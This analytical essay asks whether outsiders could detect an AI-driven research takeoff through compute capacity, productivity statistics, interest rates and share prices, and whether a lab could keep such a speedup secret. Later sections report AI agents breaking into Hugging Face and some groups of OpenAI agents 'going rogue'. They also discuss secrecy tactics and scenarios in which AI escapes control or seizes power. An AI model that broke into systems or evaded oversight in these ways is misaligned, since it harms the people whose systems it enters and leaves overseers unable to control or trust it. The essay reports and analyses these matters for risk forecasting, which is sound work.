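Estimates for whole companies vary more in quality. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. Its 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, which converts to about 1.19 million, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google also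 uses its chips for advertising and rents many of them to other companies.

### How research could triple without any outside change

All these sources show how much computing exists, but not what it is used for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Suppose a lab with 5 GW uses 1 GW for research and 4 GW for customers, then moves 2 GW from customers to research. Its research computing triples to 3 GW, but it has bought no chips and put up no buildings, and its electricity use and computing bill are about the same.

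In Cotra's simple model, tripling the computing power used for experiments with the same researchers would raise the rate of discovery by about 73%. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 37% faster.

Customers would have half as much computing to share, so they might notice higher prices, slower answers or tighter limits. But if the lab had learned to answer each request with half the computing, customers would see no difference and revenue wouldn't fall.

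Labs can redirect chips quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing for models of that class fell by 59% in the training work the company analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the total hardly changed. Satellite images could not have revealed these figures, which OpenAI published a month later.

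Even the company using a data center can change without any visible sign. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models, then in 2026 rented the whole site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. This agreement became public, but Epoch AI notes that such agreements are often secret.

### Estimating research by subtracting customer use

An outsider could try to find the research share by subtraction:

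research computing = total capacity − customer use.

OpenAI's computing in 2025 was divided about equally between the two, according to Epoch AI. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000. Suppose an outsider estimated customer use separately, from the number of users and how much they did, and got within 25%, or 220,000. The error in total capacity is about 470,000. If the two errors are independent, the error in the remainder is

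√(470,000² + 220,000²) ≈ 520,000.

Research computing could then be between 350,000 and 1.39 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had moved 400,000 from customers to research, its research computing would have grown by 46% to 1.27 million, still within that range. Comparing one year with the next would work better, because a method that overstates capacity by a fifth this year will probably do so again next year. But models also come to need less computing to run, and an outsider who missed that would overestimate customer use and so underestimate research.

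Anthropic's accounts provide a more recent test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026, and Forlini gives figures for the second quarter, so subtracting one from the other gives the first quarter. For the third quarter, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts computing costs at nearly $10 billion, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion.

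| Quarter of 2026 | Computing cost | Revenue | Computing cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 71 cents |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Third | nearly $10 billion | $16.8 billion | just under 60 cents |

Anthropic's computing bill tripled in two quarters, shortly before METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had doubled. The larger bill isn't clear evidence of a takeoff, because revenue grew even faster, by a factor of 3.6, and serving customers took a lot of computing.

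The third quarter looks more suspicious, because costs per dollar of revenue went up again. At the second quarter's ratio, Anthropic would have needed about $8.1 billion of computing, almost $2 billion less than it used. The extra could have gone to research, or it could have been capacity that Anthropic acquired before it had customers for it, since it made a series of deals with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, between May and October. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's sales growth slowed because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

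To separate research from customer use, an outsider would need to know what serving customers costs. In 2025 it cost Anthropic about 60% of revenue. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which relies on press reports, estimates $2.7 billion for serving customers and $4.1 billion for research. If serving customers still took 60% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would have accounted for the entire computing bill, which can't be right because Anthropic was also training new models. If it took only 20%, about $6.6 billion, or two thirds of the bill, would be left for research. Without better information on costs, an outsider could put the research share almost anywhere between zero and two thirds.

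Subtraction could therefore reveal a hidden research effort only if it used a very large share of a lab's computing. Even an accurate result would be hard to interpret, because labs openly use huge amounts of computing for research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, even though nobody was claiming at the time that a takeoff had begun.

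AI agents doing research would be harder still to find this way. Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers and each uses an average of $600 of AI a day, close to what OpenAI reported for its median researcher in August 2026. The cost is

2,000 × $600 × 365 ≈ $440 million a year.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so this agent use would be less than 1% of its bill. It would be about 1% of Anthropic's bill at the third quarter's rate. Average spending per user at OpenAI must be higher than the median, because the heaviest users spend more than ten times as much. But these figures are based on customer prices, which probably overstate the lab's own computing costs. Even if agent use grew tenfold, it would be only about a tenth of either company's bill, far less than the error in estimates of its computing capacity.

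### A takeoff that needs more chips

If AI can speed up research only with many more chips, outsiders will see the data centers being built long before the takeoff. A second OpenAI site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is due for completion in late 2028. More than two years earlier, in July 2026, it had no computing power online, but anyone could already see the construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the site will hold about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

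But a site of that size is no longer surprising. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months. In late 2026 the record was 1,037 MW, held by the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. If the trend continued, the largest site at the end of 2028 would have almost 6 GW. Epoch expects Shackelford to have between 1.4 and 2 GW, so it would be well below the record.

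Spending has also followed its earlier trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with a previous projection. A lab that expected its AI to take over research would order a lot of chips, but so would a lab that expected more customers, so a large order is only slightly more likely in the first case than in the second.

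A sudden change in the growth of the world's chip supply would be stronger evidence, but it would be slow to confirm. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows signs of slowing further, which may be chance or a pause between chip generations. If analysts can't tell after two years whether growth is slowing, they would probably have trouble recognizing a modest acceleration too.

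A single lab could also expand rapidly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips while total production grows at its usual pace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their combined share grew by a third each year, it would rise from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years.

Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Quadrupling it every year would then require investment in chips and data centers to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Outsiders couldn't miss such a surge in investment, but by then they would already have noticed the faster economic growth.

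### Whether experiments are limited by computing

A takeoff would be harder to detect from chip purchases if better researchers could get more out of the same chips. A million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips if every promising idea needed a large test run. But if they could find good ideas with small experiments, or by thinking harder before each one, a lab could speed up a great deal without new chips.

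OpenAI describes computing as a "gating factor" for progress that may matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks. When work on Astra stopped needing some chips in August 2026, staff found other uses for them within a week. This supports OpenAI's description, since staff apparently had experiments waiting. But those experiments may have been much less valuable than the ones they replaced, in which case more chips would have helped only a little.

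OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, as the use of coding agents rose. Agents may have let people run more experiments on the same number of chips, but the company's computing capacity also grew significantly over that period, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

In its filing, Anthropic similarly warns investors that its ability to develop and train models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". This is weaker evidence about experiments, because Anthropic also needs many of the same chips to serve customers and has to explain why it is about to spend over $500 billion on computing.

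So computing probably limits experiments, but that doesn't rule out a large speedup with a fixed number of chips. In Cotra's model, extra labor speeds up discovery even when the hardware stays the same. Agents might also reduce the computing each discovery needs, for instance by catching a bug before a run starts. The first part of a takeoff could therefore come from software improvements alone, even if later parts needed more chips.

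Outside measurements would barely detect that first part. H100-equivalents count hardware, so if a better algorithm lets a lab train the same model with half the computation, its effective compute doubles but the count stays the same. Electricity use might rise a little, since sites' average draw is typically 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Agents that kept every chip busy could raise consumption by 25 to 67%, but a surge in customer demand would have the same effect.

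A lab that then ran short of chips for its experiments could first reassign chips that were serving customers, as in the 5 GW example. It could begin using them within days, while a new data center takes at least a year. The first sign outside the lab might be a price increase or a tighter usage limit, but companies also introduce these when they have too many customers.

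## Whether economic statistics and markets would register a takeoff in time

Economic statistics mostly reflect AI once businesses outside the labs use it, which takes time. Faster AI research would take at least five months, and more likely years, to affect official US productivity figures, so a rapid takeoff could be over first. Markets react much sooner because prices depend on what investors expect, but economists disagree about whether good news for AI should push interest rates up or down.

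### From a better model to a published statistic

Faster research can raise measured output only after a lab releases its better models, businesses adopt them and reorganize their work, and statisticians measure the result.

Judging by the models of 2026, release takes one to four months. Adoption has taken much longer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but widespread adoption by US businesses only began to accelerate in 2025, according to Census Bureau data cited in PIMCO's *The AI-Driven Productivity Tide May Not Lift All Boats*.

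Companies that adopt AI may not benefit immediately. Economists describe a J-curve, in which heavy early investment in a new technology hides the first gains. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) reports the view that the United States is already entering the phase when the gains appear. The same article quotes a skeptic, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who says that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

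Publication adds a few more months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures productivity, or output per hour worked, by quarter. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's first estimate for July to September 2026, growth of 3.6% a year, on November 6, about five weeks after the quarter ended. On December 8 the bureau raised the figure to 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

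| Step | Delay in recent experience |
|---|---|
| First internal use to release | 1 to 4 months |
| Release to widespread business use | more than 2 years for the first chatbots |
| Widespread use to reorganized work | unknown, possibly years |
| Start of a quarter to its first productivity estimate | about 4 months |
| First estimate to revised estimate | about 1 month |

Businesses should adopt later models faster, because one that already pays for a model can switch to its successor in a day. But even if every customer benefited immediately, the statistics would show the effect five months late, after one month for release and four for publication. If adoption took two years again, the whole takeoff could happen before the statistics showed any of it.

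### Why research inside a lab barely counts in GDP

GDP is the market value of what an economy produces for final use. When a lab's AI agents write code for the lab itself, nobody buys the code, so it has no market price. US statisticians count a company's own research as investment, but they value it at what it cost. If a lab replaced researchers who cost $1 billion a year with agents that cost $100 million and made three times as many discoveries, the value of its research in GDP would fall by 90%.

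The sums are in any case tiny relative to the economy. In the earlier example, 2,000 researchers might spend $440 million a year on agents, which is about 0.001% of US GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

AI labs' sales to customers count toward GDP, but they are small compared with the economy. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That equals about 0.16% of US GDP, which overstates OpenAI's contribution because some customers are abroad and much of the money pays for computing that other companies produce. If OpenAI doubled its revenue in a year, it would add at most 0.16 percentage points to GDP growth.

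Ordinary revisions would hide a change that small. Reuters reported that the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% a year. This added about 0.2% to the quarter's estimated output, or roughly $70 billion at an annual rate, more than OpenAI's total sales.

### Christiano's doublings and Kokotajlo's objection

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts points out that this gave forecasters something to measure, where earlier criteria had been ambiguous. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output that doubles in eight years grows by about 9% a year, and output that doubles in four grows by about 19%. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about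 a one-in-three chance.

This test would detect a takeoff that spreads through the economy over many years. Observers would not need to wait the full four years, because world growth of even 9% would be extraordinary. But a takeoff that lasted less than two years inside a few labs could finish before growth changed, and the test would classify it only afterwards.

Even steady AI progress might noticeably affect GDP only near the end of a takeoff. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.4% of output, about the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as a share of US GDP, and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth would be 3.4% in the first year, 4.4% in the third, 8% in the fifth and 20% in the seventh. For the first three years, an economist could easily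 mistake this for a good stretch of ordinary growth. If the AI part grew tenfold each year instead, total growth would go from 7% to 37% to about 250%, too quickly for output to double over four years before it doubled in one.

GDP would give no warning of the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky expects, in which growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone.

Kokotajlo makes a broader argument in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some AI abilities would speed up the economy and others could bring about the point of no return, with different delays before each effect. He sees no reason to expect both effects at the same time, and thinks the point of no return could easily come years before the economy speeds up.

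Several of his examples depend on cost and time. An AI that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for it. Raising world output means building factories and displacing established companies, which could take longer than seizing power. A government might also keep the best AI for itself. In the example closest to a software-only takeoff, AI improves research tools so fast that much more dangerous inventions exist before the earlier ones have raised growth above 3%.

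Kokotajlo also points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until about 1850. He warns against relying on such analogies, and his scenarios show only that GDP could register a takeoff late.

One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before a catastrophe. He replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating 30% of human tasks, and that AI capable of that could probably also do something irreversible. The disagreement depends on how closely the skills that make money resemble the dangerous ones. Outsiders could miss a takeoff even if only a weaker version of his argument holds, in which AI becomes good at AI research before businesses use it widely elsewhere.

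### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before output doubled. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he asks whether computing and AI are about to accelerate growth sharply. The answer depends mainly on whether information technology can substitute for ordinary labor and capital. If it can't, whatever remains scarce will limit growth.

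He proposed six tests: easy substitution of capital for labor, and rises in productivity growth, capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to output, the share of capital that consists of information technology, and productivity gains that official accounts miss. He concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the paper, takes this to mean not before 2100, and notes that productivity growth had been slowing, whereas an approaching singularity should speed it up.

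Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps the tests on productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. The lab dropped two others because they are hard to measure. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because a takeoff might raise it while companies build data centers and lower it once the machines become very productive.

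The lab added other measures, bringing the total to 12. It compares each measure's average over the past year with simulations based on that measure's behavior before 2020, in which any trend stops in 2010. An average higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 80% counts as mild evidence. These were the results on July 1, 2026.

| Evidence | Measures |
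|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labor productivity and in total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Even the two strong results provide little evidence about a takeoff in 2026, because both measures were continuing a long upward trend. The lab deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence, but a trend that began before language models existed could continue without them.

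These tests are best suited to a takeoff in which machines replace workers across the economy over several years. If a takeoff needed many more chips, the equipment and electricity measures might change earlier. A software-only takeoff inside a lab would affect none of the measures at first. Averaging over a year adds to the delay because a change that began six months ago appears at only about half its size.

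### What the 2026 figures show

The third quarter of 2026 looks at first like the start of a takeoff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports the fastest productivity growth since 2020, with output rising at a 4.9% annual rate while hours worked stayed the same. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, and the economy lost jobs in November, though economists told Reuters the loss was probably a blip.

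Productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, though. It was 2.4% over the whole year, so it averaged only about 1.6% in the three quarters before the jump. The yearly figure is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell.

AI could be raising these figures in more than one way. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes how St. Louis Fed researchers count AI's contribution to GDP through equipment, software, research and data center construction. This spending adds to GDP before anyone uses the finished product. AI may also be helping workers produce more, but those gains would come from models that businesses had already adopted by the summer.

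A takeoff that began in the summer of 2026 could hardly have affected productivity in the third quarter, so that quarter's jump is about as likely with a takeoff as without one. Weak productivity would have been no more informative. METR estimated in the fall that Anthropic's progress had doubled, while productivity over the year was near its historical average. We would expect this order of events if Kokotajlo's argument is right, but also if the speedup never spread beyond Anthropic.

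AI companies' revenue figures are available sooner than national statistics, but they are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI's revenue hardly changed between September and November, according to Fortune, although in October its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Anthropic's did. Better models usually attract customers, but so do lower prices. A lab in a takeoff might also sell less to keep chips for its own research.

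### Interest rates as an earlier signal

Investors don't have to wait for output to rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would already be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would have to offer more to attract the remaining savings. In its simplest form, the argument is

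real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction.

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists often set it at about 2. Suppose investors were certain that growth would stay at 2% for five years and then jump to 10% for the next five. Average growth over the decade would be four points higher than if it stayed at 2%, so the ten-year real rate would rise by eight points. The actual rate was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If the formula is right, investors didn't think such a jump was at all likely.

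They could still take the possibility seriously. If they gave the same jump a 10% chance, the ten-year rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. That rise would be hard to detect, because long-term rates move by more than that for other reasons. The yield on 30-year US government bonds ranged from 4.63% to 5.66% in the year to November 23, 2026, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

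Treasury yields rose in 2026. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports an analysis by the housing economist Tom Lawler, who attributed the rise mainly to investors expecting higher short-term rates and found that their inflation expectations had barely changed. This fits the theory, but investors can expect higher rates for reasons unrelated to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI affects long-run interest rates.

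Other economists doubt that rates would rise at all. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models a case in which growth goes from 2% to 11% but the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. This can happen if most of the gains go to owners of risky assets. Households that buy safe bonds might then expect to be poorer even though the economy is growing, and would want to save more. Greater uncertainty about the future also encourages saving. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) concludes instead that changing beliefs about AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough.

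Even a model that supports the original argument can predict only a small effect on interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from AI investment that long-run growth could average about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point.

The best direct evidence comes from bond prices around model releases. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simple theory, this would mean good news for AI made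 investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

Kung, Lustig and Paron offer a more natural explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth brings in more tax but adds little to government spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully took it into account. So investors could be buying bonds because they have become more optimistic about AI.

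The pattern may also depend on which releases researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* finds that yields rose by about 0.1 points around the typical release of a model with downloadable weights. With those releases included, the total effect of AI on yields is hard to distinguish from zero.

An outsider who saw interest rates move therefore wouldn't know whether a rise or a fall pointed to a takeoff. Unchanged rates would be only weak evidence against one. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that low rates could mean either that transformative AI is far away or that markets are badly wrong about it.

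### AI share prices and what investors know

Kokotajlo suggested the market value of leading AI companies as a better guide than GDP. Investors could not buy shares in Anthropic itself until November 19, 2026, when it went public at $83 a share. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. That was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors clearly expected rapid growth, but they could have done so without expecting a takeoff.

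The price then fell below $83 within a week, as Terrats (2026) reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but by December 4 it was about 45% above $83. Anthropic's research can't have slowed and sped up by nearly that much in two weeks. Bond yields fell on each of the six trading days up to November 23, but they had fallen that far over six days only a month earlier, so the listing may have had nothing to do with the drop.

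AI shares had also fallen sharply on November 5, the day METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) blamed worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the effect of the midterm elections on data center construction. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, and faster research is only one influence on those. A takeoff might lower the price if investors thought a government would take control of the company or stop it from selling its best models.

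Prices would be more useful if investors had private information. Large investors can pay for detailed estimates of data center capacity, and a private company may tell its backers things it tells nobody else. Once its shares trade publicly, US rules generally forbid it to give important news to selected investors first. Anthropic's shareholders therefore learned about its research mainly from public documents, including the risk warnings in its filing.

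Some information may still leak into prices. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields seemed to start moving before models came out, and noted that outside experts had early access to some of them. If those experts' impressions reached investors, the market might give the public a little advance notice of a strong model. But these experts see a finished model and learn little about how fast the lab is building the next one. The lab's own staff know its pace, but insider-trading law forbids them to trade on it.

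## Whether a company would hide a speedup and could keep it secret

If a takeoff began inside a lab, the staff would know before any investor did. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a secret takeoff somewhat unlikely but plausible. In 2026 the leading companies warned publicly that AI might soon speed up its own development, but they were less open about details. A company would therefore probably find it easier to hide the size of a speedup than its existence.

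### Why a company might hide a takeoff

The essay's author accepts that AI companies have rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but thinks this could change. A lab whose AI could do research would care less about selling it to millions of people and have more to fear from talking about it.

Competitors might react to news of a takeoff by racing harder, since the winner could take most of the market. A foreign state might steal the model and quickly catch up if it had enough chips to run it. The lab would tighten security to prevent theft, and this would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what the model could do.

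Officials who saw a military advantage in a speedup might press the company to keep quiet, because states usually keep large military projects secret. The company might also hide its progress from the government itself, for fear that officials would shut it down, slow it down or take it over.

| Motive | Who the company wants to keep uninformed | Who might still know |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from its own government | Foreign states | Some officials |
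| Fear of theft | Foreign states and criminals | Officials the company briefs in private |
| Fear of a harder race | Rival labs | Officials the company briefs in private |
| Fear of regulation or a takeover | Its own government | Staff, perhaps some investors |

All four motives would leave the public uninformed, but only the last gives a company a reason to deceive its own government.

### How many people would have to keep the secret

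Skeptics usually object that hundreds of employees would know, and somebody would talk. The essay's answer is that AI agents would do most of the work. Its hypothetical example is a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who can't leave the site, takes regular lie-detector tests and has every conversation monitored. Few companies could treat people this way, but similar measures would be easy with AI agents, because a company can record everything an agent does and erase its memory afterwards.

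A few scientists could then direct thousands of agents. The company could move other employees to unrelated projects, so that nobody noticed a wave of departures. It could also use AI to watch staff computers for leaks and to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

A simple model shows why the number of people matters. If each of n people has a chance p of leaking in any month, and they act independently, then over m months

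P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × m).

Suppose each person who knows about the speedup has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given month, and the takeoff lasts six months. If 1,000 people know, a leak is almost certain. If 100 know, the probability is 45%, and if 20 know, it is 11%. The probability for a small team might be even lower because the company would choose people it trusted, but people might also be more willing to leak a secret that frightened them.

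Labs would also have to reorganize to get down to 20 people. One reviewer of the essay doubted that they would, because labs respect their employees' wishes and large organizations change slowly. The author thought this objection was reasonable but not decisive if senior leaders wanted the change. A company that suddenly moved most of its researchers elsewhere would also give them reason to wonder why.

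Staff may come to know less even if nobody withholds information from them. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) compared today's researchers to managers of AI employees. He expects them to become more like a board of directors that depends on AI-written explanations once AI does the whole research process. He quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who said he barely looks at raw code anymore. A potential whistleblower in that position might know that research was going faster but be unable to explain how.

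AI workers have already revealed one secret unintentionally, though. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and outsiders learned from the break-in that OpenAI had an unreleased model stronger than any it sold.

### Paying for a takeoff without showing it

A company that hid its best models would still need money. The essay's estimates for the cost of an intelligence explosion range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with a working range of $10 billion to $100 billion. Private investors have funded projects of that size, such as the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in current money) and the Gorgon gas project ($54 billion). A lab could also sell weaker models, or give a few rich customers, such as trading firms, limited access to strong ones.

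Selling weaker models looks more feasible now than when the author wrote, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its computing bill. But the company had also committed to far more future computing than its current sales could pay for. To raise capital on the stock market, it had to publish the filing that warned of dramatic acceleration, which was one of the year's clearest public signs of a speedup.

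### Why companies might prefer to tell people

The essay lists other reasons for openness. A lab may need data from customers to train strong models, and a well-known product attracts job applicants. Some founders enjoy launching things.

A commenter on the essay added that competition weakens the incentive for secrecy, because a lab gains less from keeping a slightly better model to itself if cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do. The commenter thought the evidence so far was mostly against secrecy. They also thought that if only one or two firms could start an intelligence explosion, governments would at least know whom to watch. The author replied that perhaps three companies might attempt one at the same time, and that the argument for secrecy didn't require a single leader.

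Companies' actions in 2026 support the commenter, because a company determined to hide a speedup would not have taken them. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon begin building its own successors, and it wanted all labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules because it worried that AI could accelerate its own development (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Anthropic also let METR study the pace of its research.

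The companies had something to gain from speaking. Rivals can't coordinate a slowdown that nobody has told them about, and a company that warns about powerful AI also tells investors and job applicants that it has it. These incentives might disappear if the speedup were much larger. A lab working twice as fast as before can say so without revealing much, but one working ten times as fast would have more to lose from theft or a government takeover. The essay's author expects many founders would change their minds about openness at that point.

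Companies have also been selective about what they let outsiders examine. According to Kokotajlo, several groups of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, but the company let METR investigate only one incident and gave it six days on site.

### What would make an employee's warning credible

The essay discusses what an employee would have to report to convince the public that an intelligence explosion had begun. A post saying that AI was massively speeding up research would probably sound like hype, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims. The author is a little more hopeful that reports of real harm caused by AI would convince people. The Hugging Face break-in suggests the author was right, since it led to an outside investigation and came up repeatedly in Kokotajlo's testimony.

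Another commenter thought a whistleblower would need documents, such as logs of a model doing research by itself, papers explaining a breakthrough, or many internal messages. The author became somewhat more optimistic after this exchange, and advised employees to decide what they would need to see before speaking and whom they would contact. The commenter also suggested that a lab could protect its secret by spreading false leaks, so that people would ignore a real one.

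In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted the year's most widely read warning on X, writing that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He released no documents with it. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his shares. Giving up the shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

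Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weak evidence about the pace of research. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition would lead to. Someone with those fears might have resigned whether or not a takeoff had begun. If such a resignation is 1.2 times as likely during a takeoff as otherwise, it would raise the probability of a takeoff from 10% to about 12%. Dated internal logs that were 20 times as likely during a takeoff would raise it from 10% to 69%.

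Lawmakers reacted more broadly to the warning than they had to earlier ones from lab employees, and one Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, asked for a special session of Congress, as BNN Bloomberg reported. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". But in October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach", according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026).

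Kokotajlo testified on September 30, three weeks after Coxon's warning, and Congress had not yet voted on anything. In those three weeks, a lab with a tenfold speedup would make as much progress as it used to make in seven months.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organization.

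OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that the company denied the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI said it needed a high degree of trust, but didn't explain what each person had done.

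In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they acted within the company's norms. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI was still working out its rules. He said on X that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable to humans. He says senior people at OpenAI knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

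Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the three have their reputations to defend. Neither side says the dispute was about a hidden speedup, but the case still matters for detecting one because staff who saw what happened may be more cautious about talking to outsiders. Although 394 OpenAI employees had earlier signed a petition on the pace of AI development, the three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. In the leak model, halving each person's chance of talking would lower the probability of a leak from 45% to 26% if 100 people knew the secret, but the probability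 would still be 95% if 1,000 people knew.

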